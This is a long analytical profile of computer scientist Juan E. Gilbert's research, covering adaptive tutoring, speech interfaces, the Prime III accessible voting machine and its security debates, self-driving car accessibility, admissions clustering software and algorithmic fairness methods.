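# Juan E. Gilbert: human-centered computing research and his role in the University of Florida's AI initiative

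## Tutoring software and speech interfaces, 1999 to 2015

Juan E. Gilbert is an American computer scientist at the University of Florida (UF). He designs and tests technology for people whom ordinary software tends to serve badly, such as voters with disabilities or older people shopping online. His best-known system, Prime III, lets people vote on the same machine by touch, voice or switch. He holds the National Medal of Technology and Innovation. In *Research Statement*, Gilbert calls his work "Computing for Social Good" and describes it as combining human-centered computing and AI. The Conversation, a website where academics write for the general public, gives a longer list of his subjects, from data warehousing to brain-computer interfaces.

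Gilbert received his doctorate from the University of Cincinnati in 2000 and taught at Auburn University until 2009. According to his website, he then chaired Clemson University's Human Centered Computing Division until 2014 and UF's computer science department from 2015 to 2025.

Human-centered computing is the design and testing of computer systems starting from people's needs, abilities, culture and circumstances. For example, a human-centered designer of a railway ticket machine would start with a traveler who has one free hand, four minutes to spare and a weak grasp of the local language, rather than with the fare database. The designer would then test the machine with people like that before anyone installed it.

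A multimodal interface lets people give and receive information in several ways, such as touch, speech, sound and switches. On a phone map, for example, the user can type or speak an address and get directions both as a line on the screen and as a voice. Universal design means designing one product that people with and without disabilities can all use, instead of a separate product for disabled people. A lever door handle is easier than a round knob both for someone with arthritis and for someone carrying a box. Gilbert's work often combines the two ideas, because adding a second mode is a direct way to make one product usable by everybody. A blind user can listen to the speech and a deaf user can read the screen on the same machine.

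### Arthur

Gilbert's doctoral thesis described Arthur, a web-based tutoring system. He and his adviser, Chia Y. Han, also presented it in two journal papers, "Adapting Instruction in Search of 'A Significant Difference'" (1999) and "Arthur: A Personalized Instructional System" (2002). The first title plays on a familiar result from research on distance teaching, where comparisons of the same course in two media usually find no significant difference in how much students learn. Gilbert and Han looked for a difference in a course that adapts to the student.

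Arthur gave each student several instructors, whereas in a classroom one teacher explains a point to many students, usually in one way. The system divided a course into small concepts and held several explanations of each, which might use audio, pictures or plain text. After working through one explanation, the student took a quiz. Students who scored 80% or more moved on to the next concept, and those who scored lower got a different explanation of the same one. The 80% rule comes from mastery learning, the educational psychologist Benjamin Bloom's idea that a course should hold every student to the same standard but let each take as long as needed to reach it.

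Arthur also recorded which concepts each student had passed or failed, and used that record to assign a teaching method when the student returned for a similar course. In a 2000 workshop paper, Gilbert applied case-based reasoning to the choice of method. This technique solves a new problem by reusing the solution to the most similar earlier one. The simplest way for a tutor to do this would be to find an earlier student with a similar pattern of passes and failures, and start with the explanation that worked for that student.

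None of this requires a questionnaire about how the student likes to learn. It also doesn't depend on people having fixed learning styles, because a different explanation might help anyone who didn't understand the first.

Gilbert and Swanier (2008), in *Learning Styles*, give figures on how 89 undergraduate volunteers in a course on the programming language C++ did with the tutoring software. The students worked through five lessons on pointers, which are variables that hold the memory address of other data and which beginners find hard. None of them had studied pointers before. Each lesson came in seven versions, and in this study the students chose which one to use. They could switch versions only after scoring below 80%.

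Students took an average of 2.47 attempts to pass the first lesson, 1.72 for the second, 1.25 for the third and 1.80 for the last. The paper gives two different averages for the fourth, 1.48 and 1.28. When students had to repeat a lesson, they used an average of 2.25 different versions. Gilbert and Swanier conclude that a student's learning style fluctuates from lesson to lesson, because otherwise a student who had found a version that worked should have passed the rest easily with it.

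That conclusion is weakly supported. The lessons differed in difficulty, which would make the number of attempts vary whether or not learning styles exist. No group of students repeated a lesson with the same explanation, so the study can't separate the effect of changing the version from the effect of going over the material again. The paper also states that students repeated each lesson at least once, but its reported average of 1.25 attempts for the third lesson means that at least three quarters of them passed it the first time.

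The comparison between versions is more interesting. These are the average numbers of attempts it took to pass:

| Version | Explanation before examples | Examples before explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2.86 | 1.42 |
| Text with pictures | 2.78 | 1.46 |
| Text with audio | 1.79 | 1.50 |
| Hands-on puzzles, with audio and pictures | not offered | 2.86 |

In all three media that offered both orders, students who saw the examples first made fewer attempts, and with plain text they made half as many. Gilbert and Swanier recommend that teachers of pointers put examples first, contrary to usual classroom practice. But the students chose their own versions, which may account for a good part of the difference. The hands-on version had the most in it and tied for the worst result, possibly because students who were already lost turned to it as a last resort. The paper also doesn't explain how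 Gilbert and Swanier counted a student who failed with one version and passed with another.

The study was based on learning-style theory. EduTechWiki's *Learning style* quotes Willingham and colleagues, who wrote in 2015 that learning-style theories "have not panned out". Arthur's basic loop of explaining, testing and explaining again differently never depended on the theory, so this criticism doesn't apply to it.

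Gilbert kept working on tutors after Arthur, including some with on-screen characters. He published "Learning C With Adam" with Wilson and Gupta in 2005. In 2008, he and eight co-authors published a paper on teaching algebra through virtual instructors designed to be culturally relevant to the students. Gilbert reports that culture can raise interest, satisfaction and ease of use in computing applications. These are useful in a classroom, but they don't guarantee that students learn algebra.

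### Speech on the telephone and in the search box

Some of these tutors talked, and speech was the other main line of Gilbert's work at Auburn. An early application was police work. An officer checking a car at the roadside has to look at a screen and type instead of watching the driver. Gilbert lists two grants for a spoken alternative, both led by his colleague Chapman: $20,000 in 2002 and 2003 for a voice interface to wireless law-enforcement systems, and $39,471 in 2003 for a telephone version suited to field use. Gilbert, Chapman and Garhyan described the resulting system in "VoiceLETS Backs Up First Responders" (2005).

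Telephone voice interfaces of that period generally worked in short, rigid turns. The system played a prompt, such as a request for a license plate, and the recognizer compared the sound of the caller's answer with a grammar, a list of the phrases the designer allowed at that point in the call. The system then read back its best match for confirmation, looked up the record and spoke the result in a synthetic voice.

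The grammar made this workable, because distinguishing only letters and digits is far easier than recognizing any English sentence. Even so, B, D, P and T sound much alike over a phone line, and one wrong letter brings up somebody else's car. Confirming every entry guards against such errors but makes the call longer. Whether the extra time is worthwhile depends on sirens, traffic noise and how much of a hurry the officer is in, so it is hard to judge from tests in a quiet room.

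Spoken search is harder, because a person can search for anything and no designer can list the phrases in advance. Zhong and Gilbert took up this problem in "A Context-Aware Language Model for Spoken Query Retrieval" (2005). A language model, in the sense speech researchers used at the time, is a table or formula that gives the probability of a string of words before anyone has heard a sound. The classic recognizer combines it with a second model, of how words sound, and picks the words with the highest product:

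P(words | sound) ∝ P(sound | words) × P(words)

A context-aware model replaces the last term with P(words | context), where the context might be the topic of the search or the words around an uncertain word.

Suppose someone asks for "weather in Austin" on a bad line, and the sound fits "Boston" slightly better, at 0.6 against 0.4 for "Austin". (These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is standard.) If both cities are equally likely beforehand, the recognizer wrongly picks Boston. Now suppose the same person has just searched for hotels near the Texas Capitol, so the model gives Austin a probability of 0.8 and Boston 0.2. Austin scores 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and Boston scores 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the recognizer picks Austin from the same sound.

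The same arithmetic can also cause errors. A Texan who is packing for a trip to Boston, and clearly says so, may get the weather for Austin if the model gives context too much weight. A context model has to be useful for unusual queries as well as typical ones.

Current voice assistants have largely overcome this version of the problem. Neural networks trained on huge amounts of speech can handle free phrasing, and large language models can use the whole conversation as context, so designers now focus more on what the assistant should do with the words than on recognizing them.

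### Older shoppers and drivers

By the end of the 2000s Gilbert was also studying how talking software affects its users. One group of studies concerned older people and online stores. It began in 2008 with a $10,000 outreach grant at Auburn, which Chattaraman led. It grew into a project on conversational agents for older users, with Gilbert as principal investigator. The US National Science Foundation gave that project $583,814 for 2009 to 2012.

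The agents were on-screen characters that stood in for a shop assistant. In "Virtual agents in retail websites" (2012), Chattaraman, Kwon and Gilbert reported that older users benefited from this simulated social contact. The team's other papers, from 2011 to 2014, dealt with how an agent should look, what persona it should have, and how technical help compares with social support. Chattaraman was first author of most of them, and the team later worked on AI shopping assistants.

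An experiment with such an agent can show whether older people respond well to it at first. It's much weaker evidence of how they will respond on the tenth visit, when the novelty has gone and they just want to return a pair of shoes. A friendly character that makes people more willing to buy helps the store right away, but it helps shoppers only if the store deserves their business.

Distraction is a more serious problem in speech interfaces for drivers than in those for shoppers, because a distracted driver can kill someone. BMW paid $46,550 for research on spoken help inside the vehicle in 2011 and 2012, the first of four BMW grants in Gilbert's list totaling about $185,000. "Help on the road" (2015), a paper on the same subject by Alvarez, Alnizami, Dunbar, Jackson and Gilbert, examines how consulting the vehicle's manual affects driving and compares different modalities for doing so.

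A driver who listens to a speech interface can keep looking at the road, but listening to instructions and working out what to ask next also take attention. Because a driver can look straight ahead and still react late, the comparison needs an experiment.

An experiment with a clean result can rank the ways of consulting a manual by how much they disturb driving, but it cannot establish whether putting a talking manual in every car would make the roads safer. Crashes are too rare to count in a study of ordinary size, so researchers measure things like lane keeping and speed instead. Drivers in an experiment also consult the manual because the researcher asks them to, while on a real road many would wait for a red light or never open it. An easier manual may also tempt people to use it at 70 miles an hour.

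Gilbert's interest in hands-free control extended beyond speech to brain-computer interfaces. He, Andujar, Crawford and Jackson held a $300,000 Intel grant for work on these interfaces from 2015 to 2017. In 2016, UF hosted a race in which pilots steered small drones with brain signals picked up by headsets.

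## Voting machines and self-driving cars for people with disabilities, 2002 to 2024

The 2000 US presidential election was decided by a few hundred votes in Florida, where officials argued over punch cards that voters hadn't fully punched. Congress responded with the Help America Vote Act of 2002 (HAVA), which phased out punch-card systems and gave the states roughly $3 billion, part of it for new machines. The act also required every polling place to have at least one machine that people with disabilities can use. In Undark's *A Scientist's Quest for an Accessible, Unhackable Voting Machine* (2022), Michelle Bishop of the National Disability Rights Network says that the older systems "essentially disenfranchised large numbers of voters."

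Gilbert agreed with the aim of the act but thought Congress had made a mistake. If a polling place has one accessible machine, disabled voters use that machine and everyone else votes some other way. On the computing podcast ACM ByteCast (2024), he compared this to "separate but equal", the doctrine that once made racial segregation legal in the United States. He recalls that when he raised the objection, people told him there was no other way. By 2003, he and his students had a prototype of Prime III, a single machine meant for every voter.

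### One contest on Prime III

A blind voter choosing a governor puts on a headset with a microphone. The machine reads out one candidate's name and tells her to say "vote" if she wants that person. If she says nothing, it moves on to the next name. When she hears the name she wants, she says "vote" or blows into the microphone, and the machine confirms her choice through the headset. After the last contest, it prints a paper ballot, which she turns in for counting. Voters who prefer a touchscreen or textured buttons can use them on the same machine.

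Voters never say a candidate's name, so Prime III doesn't have to recognize names. The police system described in the previous section had to distinguish B from D over a phone line, and recognizing a ballot full of unusual surnames would be much harder. Prime III only has to detect a word or two, or a puff of air, which also makes it usable for people who can't speak or use their hands. Undark reports that Gilbert changed how the system detects a voter's voice after background noise caused problems in a trial at the Alabama Institute for the Deaf and Blind.

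The design also protects privacy, since a bystander hears only "vote", but the timing could still reveal the choice. If the machine always read three names in the same order and took six seconds over each, anyone who heard "vote" after about 15 seconds would know that the voter had picked the third. Dawkins and Gilbert write in *Accessible, Private, and Independent Voting* (UXPA Magazine) that Prime III reads the options in random order. If it reshuffles them for each voter, an eavesdropper can't infer the choice from the timing. The drawback is that voters have to wait without knowing how long. With ten candidates, they hear four or five names on average before the right one.

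Writing in a candidate is harder, because the voter has to spell a name without saying it aloud. Prime III uses a modified binary search, which narrows down groups of letters instead of reading through the whole alphabet. Repeatedly halving the alphabet would find any letter in at most five yes-or-no answers. The software also predicts the rest of the name. In 2010, Dawkins and Gilbert knew of no other system that let blind voters write in a candidate privately and without help.

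### Blind voters in Alabama, then real elections

For *Universal access in e-voting for the blind*, Gilbert, McMillian and colleagues (2010) had more than 35 blind or visually impaired people use the system at the Alabama institute. They concluded that the multimodal approach was easy to use and trustworthy. Such a study can measure ease of use, but "trustworthy" here can only mean that the participants trusted the machine, because nobody can tell by listening to a headset whether the printer has put the same name on the paper.

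In *The Democracy Machine*, a 2016 article for UF's research magazine, Spence describes a blind woman who used Prime III during the work in Alabama and kept going back through the line to vote again. Some of the other blind voters had struggled with the interface, so Gilbert asked her what was wrong. She told him it was the first time in her life she had been able to vote by herself.

Wisconsin tried Prime III in the 2014 midterms. New Hampshire used it in the 2016 primary and adopted it statewide under the name one4all. Butler County, Ohio, where Gilbert grew up, followed in 2018. Gilbert had made the code open source in 2015, partly because people kept asking him, as the owner of a voting machine, which party he voted for. He hoped that all 50 states would use it and pay a fee for its upkeep.

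In *A Stateless Transparent Voting Machine*, Gilbert and Louis (2025) still describe Butler County as using the software for remote accessible voting. They say that New Hampshire certified it, but not whether polling places there still use it. Election officials in the state have been comparing new equipment from several vendors, according to Undark's *A Transparent, Open-Source Vision for U.S. Elections*. Some of that equipment scans ballots and wouldn't necessarily replace the device that marks them.

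Spence mentions $4.5 million in funding for Prime III from the US Election Assistance Commission, but Gilbert's own list of grants shows $1,188,467 as the share for Clemson, his university at the time. Gilbert received the National Medal of Technology and Innovation in 2023, four years after he learned in a confidential email that he was a nominee.

### When the machine prints the wrong name

Voters make their choices on Prime III, a ballot-marking device that then prints a paper ballot to be counted. Spence writes that there is no reason to hack it, since hacking wouldn't change the paper ballot. A hacked machine can't change a ballot that is already printed, but it can show the voter one name and print another. A recount would count the same wrong ballot, so the voter has to catch the error before the ballot goes into the scanner.

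Security researchers discuss this in terms of software independence, a concept from Rivest and Wack. Under this standard, if faulty or hacked software changes the result of an election, there must be some way to discover that the result is wrong, even if nobody has noticed the problem in the software. A ballot-marking device meets that standard only to the extent that voters read what it prints.

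In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?*, Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues tested whether voters notice when a machine prints a wrong choice on their ballot. They bought old touchscreen voting machines on eBay, modified them to print ballots, and set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. The 241 participants believed they were helping to test how usable a new machine was. Each voted on the ballot from the city's recent midterm election and got a printout with one contest altered. An observer noted who looked at the printout.

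Without any prompting, 40% of participants reviewed their ballots and only 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong. Only 7.8% could identify the error in an exit survey, so most participants had said nothing because they hadn't noticed it, not because they were shy.

The reporting rate rose to 14% on average when poll workers told people to review the printout, and to 73% when participants also had a written list of candidates to vote for and followed it. In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) required participants to compare the printout with their list, and the participants made four errors across 1,440 contests. People can evidently read a ballot accurately, but these participants knew they were looking for changes, unlike voters in an ordinary election.

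A voter who does catch the error still can't prove it, as Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, and two colleagues explained in 2020. She can get a fresh ballot, but the poll worker has no way to tell a hacked machine from a voter who touched the wrong name or is making trouble. If complaints alone could void an election, the losing side could void it by getting enough people to complain.

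Bernhard and colleagues therefore recommend hand-marked paper ballots as the safest choice until someone shows that voters check machine-marked ones in real elections. This is good advice for most voters, but for Gilbert it brings back the arrangement he objected to in 2002, because a blind voter can't mark a paper ballot privately and would still need a separate machine. Using ballot-marking devices only for disabled voters limits how many votes a hacker can reach, but it also puts the whole security risk on those voters, some of whom can't see the printout.

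Gilbert and Louis add that pens have their own weaknesses. A dishonest election worker needs less than three seconds to fill in a contest that the voter left blank, and nobody can detect the change afterward. They concede that this kind of fraud doesn't scale, because someone has to mark each stolen vote by hand, whereas one piece of malware can alter thousands.

### A printer behind the screen

Gilbert designed a machine that makes the printed ballot hard to ignore. In late 2020 he received a transparent box with a 27-inch touchscreen, put a printer inside, and connected it to Prime III. The voter touches a name on the screen and watches the machine print it on the ballot behind the glass. To continue, the voter must touch the glass directly over the printed name. This makes the check part of each contest instead of a separate proofreading stage that voters could skip.

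*A study of ballot anomaly detection with a transparent voting machine* (Gilbert, Laurenceau and Louis, 2021) tested the design with a machine that deliberately misprinted one choice on a 12-contest ballot. Appel reports in *Juan Gilbert's Transparent BMD* (CITP Blog) that 36% of participants noticed the wrong vote and said so, while another 41% noticed but said nothing until asked.

Gilbert and Louis compare the machine's combined detection rate of 77% with the 40% of people in Ann Arbor who reviewed their ballots, but reviewing a ballot is not the same as noticing an error. The share who noticed an error was 77% with Gilbert's machine and 7.8% in Ann Arbor, a larger gap than the one they cite. The share who reported an error without being asked was 36% with the machine and 6.6% in Ann Arbor. This second measure matters because nobody else is alerted when a voter notices an error but doesn't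 report it. The exact size of the improvement is uncertain because these were separate experiments with different people and ballots, though those differences probably don't account for such a large gap.

How much would it help in an election? Bernhard and colleagues use the example of a contest with a 1% margin and 1,000 voters at each polling place. Each vote that a hacker switches between the two leading candidates moves the margin by two, so five successful switches per polling place erase it. If voters catch and correct a share *r* of the altered ballots, the hacker has to alter 5 / (1 − *r*) of them and will cause 5*r* / (1 − *r*) complaints. Applying this formula to the two experiments gives:

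| Share of altered ballots that voters report | Ballots altered per polling place | Complaints per polling place |
|---|---|---|
| 6.6% (ordinary device, no prompting) | 5.4 | 0.35 |
| 36% (transparent machine, unprompted reports) | 7.8 | 2.8 |
| 77% (transparent machine, if everyone who noticed spoke up) | 21.7 | 16.7 |

One complaint for every three polling places would look like ordinary confusion, while nearly 17 at each would be hard to dismiss. The unprompted rate falls in between, and three complaints a day from 1,000 voters might well be ignored. A lot therefore depends on whether the 41% who stayed silent would speak up.

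The experiment itself may explain some of the participants' silence. The prompt asked them to review their selection and touch it to continue, but did not tell them what to do if it was wrong. Gilbert proposed adding an instruction to notify a poll worker. People in a study also know they are being watched, which can change how they act, a problem psychologists call the Hawthorne effect. Gilbert and four co-authors wrote a 2024 conference paper, "Two-Step Ballot Verification," on reducing this effect in vote-flipping studies.

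The test setting could bias the results in either direction. Participants may assume a wrong name is part of the test and politely carry on, but they may also read the ballot more carefully because a researcher is in the room. The participants who stayed silent in the 2021 study said they would have spoken up at a real polling place. Appel doubts this because voters often see something they think is wrong but wait until they get home to call anyone.

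### What the security experts made of it

Appel is a tough judge of voting machines. In 2009 he installed vote-stealing software on a New Jersey machine in seven minutes with a lock pick and a screwdriver. He and Gilbert knew each other's views from serving on the National Academies committee behind the 2018 report *Securing the Vote*. Appel called the transparent machine "a really good design idea" and the user studies professional work, but he didn't think the machine was ready for elections.

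Appel's biggest worry is what officials would do with the complaints. Suppose three quarters of voters notice a changed vote and three quarters of those speak up, which is better than Gilbert's machine has managed. If a hacker altered 1% of the votes in a state with three million voters, officials would receive more than 16,000 complaints, but nearly half of the alterations would remain. Appel doesn't know whether the secretary of state should call a new election if the margin is smaller than the number of votes still altered, and better printing can't resolve that question.

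He also points out that a hacked machine doesn't have to follow Gilbert's procedure. It could take all the voter's choices first and print them together at the end, like an ordinary ballot-marking device, and most voters wouldn't know that this was wrong.

Gilbert replied in the comments under Appel's post that the machine has no hard drive, runs from a read-only Blu-ray disc and restarts after every voter, so malicious code would have to be on the disc, where investigators could find it. All machines would be identical, and officials would pick one at random as a practice machine with a camera pointed at the ballot. He also predicted that voters would catch more errors than in Ann Arbor even if the machine printed everything at the end, because the paper would be facing them. He had no funding to test this.

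The disc is a real improvement, and Gilbert's slides in NIST's *Accessibility Research and Elections* already described Prime III starting from a sealed DVD. Gilbert and Louis demonstrated the benefit on two desktop computers, using a USB stick to install a version of Prime III that flipped votes in the first contest. On the computer with a hard drive, the malware survived a restart. On the one running from a disc, it worked until the restart removed it.

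As Gilbert and Louis acknowledge, this is to be expected of a computer that can't save anything. The most important attack is still possible, because someone could tamper with the disc before officials copy it for every polling place. Comparing the copies with the original would reveal a swapped disc only if the original is clean, and Gilbert and Louis put supply-chain attacks outside the scope of their paper. The camera is also less decisive than it sounds. Bernhard and colleagues argue that testing machines before or during an election can't rule out this kind of cheating, since the software may work correctly only while it is being tested.

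In spring 2022 Gilbert emailed about half a dozen experts and challenged them to hack the machine. They would have unlimited access and had to make it flip every vote to the same candidate. By September nobody had accepted. Appel said he lacked the resources to do it properly. Harri Hursti, who co-founded the voting-machine hacking event at the DEF CON conference, eventually said the machine would be welcome there the next year if hackers didn't have to sign non-disclosure agreements. Gilbert told Undark that hackers "only look at things they know they can break." That may be true, but the machine hasn't passed a test if nobody has attacked it. The challenge was also odd, because a real attacker would flip only about one vote in a hundred to avoid notice.

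Dan Wallach of Rice University called the machine promising but worried about how durable its parts were. Certification could cost Gilbert hundreds of thousands of dollars, and counties that have just bought machines may not buy again for ten years. Election Systems & Software, one of the three companies that dominate the market, gave him $10,000 for election research in 2021.

The transparent screen has a more basic limitation, given Prime III's origins, because it protects only voters who can see. A blind voter can use the same machine but can't read the name behind the glass. Universal design helps somewhat, since if everybody votes on the same machines, sighted voters may catch malware that would also alter blind voters' ballots. But malware could detect when the headset is in use and alter only those ballots. An independent device that reads the printed ballot aloud would protect blind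 voters better, as long as the same hacker couldn't get into both machines.

The Center for Civic Design's *Innovation for accessible and secure voting* (2024) finds that little progress has been made since HAVA in reconciling accessibility with security, and that advocates for accessibility and advocates for security are further apart than before. Gilbert is unusual in having worked on both for two decades. On the evidence so far, the transparent machine is better than an ordinary ballot-marking device, but it is still unclear whether it is good enough to replace a pen for voters who can use one.

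### ATLAS

Gilbert's group also worked on self-driving cars, which could give blind people a freedom that ordinary cars never have, if passengers don't need sight to use them. A blind passenger may not know whether the car has arrived or is waiting at a light, or whether the door opens onto a sidewalk or into a bicycle lane.

ATLAS is a voice interface for visually impaired passengers in self-driving vehicles. Brinkley, Daily and Gilbert described how they built it in a 2019 paper, a year after they published a survey of visually impaired consumers about these vehicles. Gilbert's publication list also includes a 2019 evaluation on the open road, which the three conducted with Posadas and Sherman, and a policy proposal on making self-driving vehicles accessible. Brinkley was first author of all four publications.

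Testing on the open road matters more for this interface than for a shopping assistant because a car in traffic may brake unexpectedly, for a dog for example, and the passenger will want to know why. In a laboratory, the researcher decides when the car stops. But ordinary rides are unlikely to include a crash or a highway breakdown, when a blind passenger riding alone would most depend on the interface for information.

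## Research on AI advice and fairness, 2006 to 2025

### Applications Quest

In June 2003 the US Supreme Court decided two cases about admissions at the University of Michigan. It let the law school consider race as one factor in an individual reading of each application, but struck down an undergraduate system that automatically gave minority applicants 20 points. Reading each application individually is slow for a university with tens of thousands of applicants. Gilbert responded with Applications Quest, software that groups qualified applicants by similarity and recommends a varied selection from them. He published the idea in 2006 and wrote or co-wrote four more journal papers on admissions by 2013.

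Gilbert explained on ACM ByteCast that people read the applications before the software, Applications Quest, works on the data. The software doesn't read essays or decide who is qualified. Suppose 100 people apply for five places and the readers find 50 qualified. Applications Quest sorts the 50 into five groups of similar applicants and recommends one person from each. A committee that took the five highest test scores might end up with five people from the same two suburbs. Gilbert calls his alternative "holistic diversity", meaning variety across many attributes, not just race or gender.

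Gilbert thinks the courts have been arguing about the wrong thing. When there are more qualified applicants than places, he argues, some qualified applicants will be rejected, and they will blame whatever seems to set the admitted applicants apart. If colleges stop considering race, he expects rejected applicants to object to preferences for the children of alumni, and then for athletes. As evidence, he cites the dispute's return to the Supreme Court 20 years after the Michigan rulings.

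Gilbert is right that dropping a criterion doesn't create any places, so someone has to lose. But that doesn't show that Applications Quest picks the losers fairly. A lottery among the 50 would fill the same five places, give everyone a 10% chance, and be much easier to explain. With Applications Quest the chances are unequal. If the five groups had 26, 12, 6, 4 and 2 members, and the college chose one person at random from each, people in the largest group would have a 1 in 26 chance and people in the smallest would have a 1 in 2 chance. A varied class may be worth that, but the 25 people rejected from the largest group would still want to know why.

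The groups also depend on which attributes the college uses and how heavily it weights them. Take three qualified applicants for two places, compared only on grades (from 0 to 1) and hometown:

| Applicant | Grades | Hometown |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0.9 | rural |
| Ben | 0.9 | urban |
| Cara | 0.5 | rural |

If a difference in hometown counts as 1 and the weights are equal, Ann is 0.4 away from Cara and 1 away from Ben, so Ann and Cara share a group and Ben is sure of a place. If grades count three times as much, Ann is 1.2 away from Cara and still 1 away from Ben. Ann now competes with Ben instead, and Cara is sure of a place, although no application has changed. Using equal weights doesn't avoid the problem, because that is also a choice.

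In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Clustering gives nobody points for race, which was an advantage under the 2003 rulings. But if race is one of the attributes, it can still decide who gets in, just as hometown did for Ben, and a college would now struggle to defend that. The software also works without race. The racial mix of the result then depends on how closely the other attributes correlate with race, and a college that chose them for that purpose would risk another lawsuit.

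### Help in choosing an air filter

Gilbert also worked on software that helps people choose products. The Auburn team that had tested on-screen shop assistants with older users later built a phone app for shoppers in physical stores. Chattaraman led the work, and Gilbert, Alikhademi and Richardson took part from UF. Their 2024 paper, "'Smart' Choice?", reports two laboratory experiments.

The app exchanged text messages with shoppers. It could go straight to a recommendation if a shopper already knew what mattered in an air filter, or otherwise suggest an attribute, explain it, and propose the filter that did best on it.

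The team modeled the conversations on four common ways people choose products. In two of them, shoppers start from attributes. They either buy whatever is best on the attribute they care about most, or apply their requirements one at a time and rule out the products that fail. In the other two, shoppers start from the products, usually brands, and either take the first one that is good enough or score every product on every attribute and buy the one with the highest total.

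In the first experiment, people found shopping with the app more enjoyable and more effortful than shopping without it, according to the abstract on Newswise. The abstract presents both as advantages of the app. Extra effort is a good sign if people were thinking harder about the filter, but not if they were struggling with the app.

Chattaraman, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Consumer Evaluations of Mobile, Conversational Decision Aids for In-Store Shopping*, describe what is evidently the second experiment. They recruited 46 men and 54 women, aged 19 to 82, to shop for an air filter in a mock home-improvement store. Each person got either an attribute-based or a product-based assistant. The attribute-based one scored higher on usefulness (3.6 against 2.9) and willingness to use it again (3.9 against 3.5). The researchers reason that people in a store already think in terms of the products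 in front of them, so help with attributes adds something.

The effect on decisions was small. After the task, participants listed the attributes they had considered at the start and end of their decision. The average number fell from 2.1 to 1.9 with the attribute-based assistant and rose from 1.9 to 2.2 with the product-based one, but this pattern was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. The report lists no measure of whether anyone bought a more suitable filter.

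People who don't much like effortful thinking enjoyed the assistant more than those who do (3.9 versus 3.4). They may also be the least likely to notice when a recommendation benefits the store more than them. The researchers had predicted that attribute-based help would be especially good for this group, but the data didn't support that.

This experiment came before ChatGPT. A current chatbot can follow any of the four strategies if the shopper asks, so the more durable finding is about starting with what the shopper needs from a filter before naming any brands.

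### What counts as fair

Richardson, who worked on the shopping app as a doctoral student, also led much of the group's research on algorithmic bias. This bias occurs when a computer system's errors or outcomes consistently disadvantage one group. She and Gilbert reviewed the field in "A Framework for Fairness" (2021). They trace the first recorded case to St George's Hospital Medical School in the 1980s, where a program for screening applicants used their names and birthplaces and marked down those whose names didn't sound white.

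Researchers measure bias by comparing groups. If a lender approves 60 of 100 applicants from one group and 40 of 100 from another, the gap is 20 percentage points. This gap is called the statistical parity difference, and it is zero when both groups have the same approval rate.

Statistical parity doesn't account for who can repay. If the 60 and the 40 are exactly the people who would have repaid their loans, the lender has made no mistakes, so a measure based on errors, such as the difference in false positive rates, shows no gap. To reach statistical parity, the lender would have to refuse good borrowers or approve bad ones. Whether it should do so depends on why the groups differ, which can't be determined from either measure.

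In *For some UF researchers, the race to build AI is outpacing efforts* (2026), an article in the student newspaper The Alligator, Gilbert says that definitions of fairness are in the "eye of the beholder" but become clear when people encounter them in practice. His claim seems right for St George's, but the lender's case remains unclear even when all the numbers are known.

The 2021 review also describes major gaps between fairness experts and practitioners, the people who build and run these systems, and attributes them to a lack of communication. *Add-Remove-or-Relabel* (Richardson, Sattigeri and colleagues, 2023) reports practitioners' complaints that many methods alter a model in ways too complicated to explain to their bosses, and that their employer or a regulator may forbid some of the changes. In interviews, practitioners preferred tools that examine their data and recommend what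 else to collect.

Gilbert told The Alligator in 2026 that little had changed since the review. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) gives his impression some support, because the research it covers still most often produces algorithms and frameworks, which practitioners have never lacked.

Gilbert's group also studied these questions in policing and medical diagnosis. Gilbert lists among his publications a 2021 review, led by Alikhademi, of predictive policing and a 2023 paper, led by Celeste, on ethnic disparities in the diagnosis of bacterial vaginosis by machine learning.

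### Add, remove or relabel

Richardson wrote the 2023 paper with Gilbert and five IBM researchers to give practitioners a method they could explain. The method changes the examples a model learns from and retrains it, rather than altering the model directly.

To do that, they need to know how each training example affects the gap between groups. They could retrain the model without each example in turn, but one of their datasets has 45,222 of them. Influence functions, a tool from statistics, give an estimate from a single trained model:

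I(z) = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

In this formula, z is one training example, θ is the model's trained parameters, L is the model's error on z, and M is the fairness gap on a separate set of data. The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. ∇L gives the direction in which z pulls the parameters. H, the Hessian matrix, describes how sharply the total error curves around the trained parameters. Its inverse converts the pull into movement, since the same pull moves the parameters further where the error curves less. ∇M gives the effect of that movement on the gap.

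Suppose a model has one parameter, with invented values ∇M = 0.5, H = 2 and ∇L = −0.4. The influence is −0.5 × ½ × (−0.4) = 0.1, which is positive, so giving this example more weight would widen the gap. With 1,000 training examples, removing this one should narrow the gap by 0.1/1,000, or 0.01 percentage points. Removing 100 like it should narrow the gap by about one percentage point, though the estimate gets less accurate as more examples are removed, because the formula assumes small changes.

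Richardson and colleagues call examples that widen the gap opponents and those that narrow it proponents. The procedure is:

1. Train the model and measure the gap on separate data.
2. Calculate the influence of every training example.
3. Rank the examples and keep the most influential, up to the point where the curve of average influence bends.
4. Change the training data.
5. Train the model again, then stop or repeat.

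In the fourth step, a practitioner can remove opponents, duplicate proponents, or flip opponents' labels, assuming the labels may be wrong. They can also keep an opponent and duplicate its nearest neighbor with the opposite label to offset it. If new data is available, they can add examples that a second model predicts to be proponents.

The choice depends on what the practitioner is allowed to do:

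| Practitioner's situation | Suitable changes |
|---|---|
| Free to change anything | Any; removing opponents worked best overall |
| Rules forbid deleting or relabeling data | Duplicate examples or add new ones |
| No new data available | Duplicate or relabel examples |
| Outside auditor with no view of the model's workings | Add new examples, with the model owner's cooperation |

The researchers tested the method on three standard datasets: records of more than 20,000 law students, data on 45,222 people from the 1994 census, and data on 6,900 offenders from Broward County, Florida, whom the COMPAS software had assessed for risk of reoffending. They removed protected attributes such as race before training, but the models still treated the groups differently.

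Removing opponents narrowed the gap and removing proponents widened it, as the formula predicts. The new methods generally left smaller gaps than older techniques for reweighting or relabeling data, and sometimes the model was also more accurate. The best method varied with the dataset. A single round often needed fewer changes and kept accuracy higher than repeated rounds, but it brought the gap to zero less reliably.

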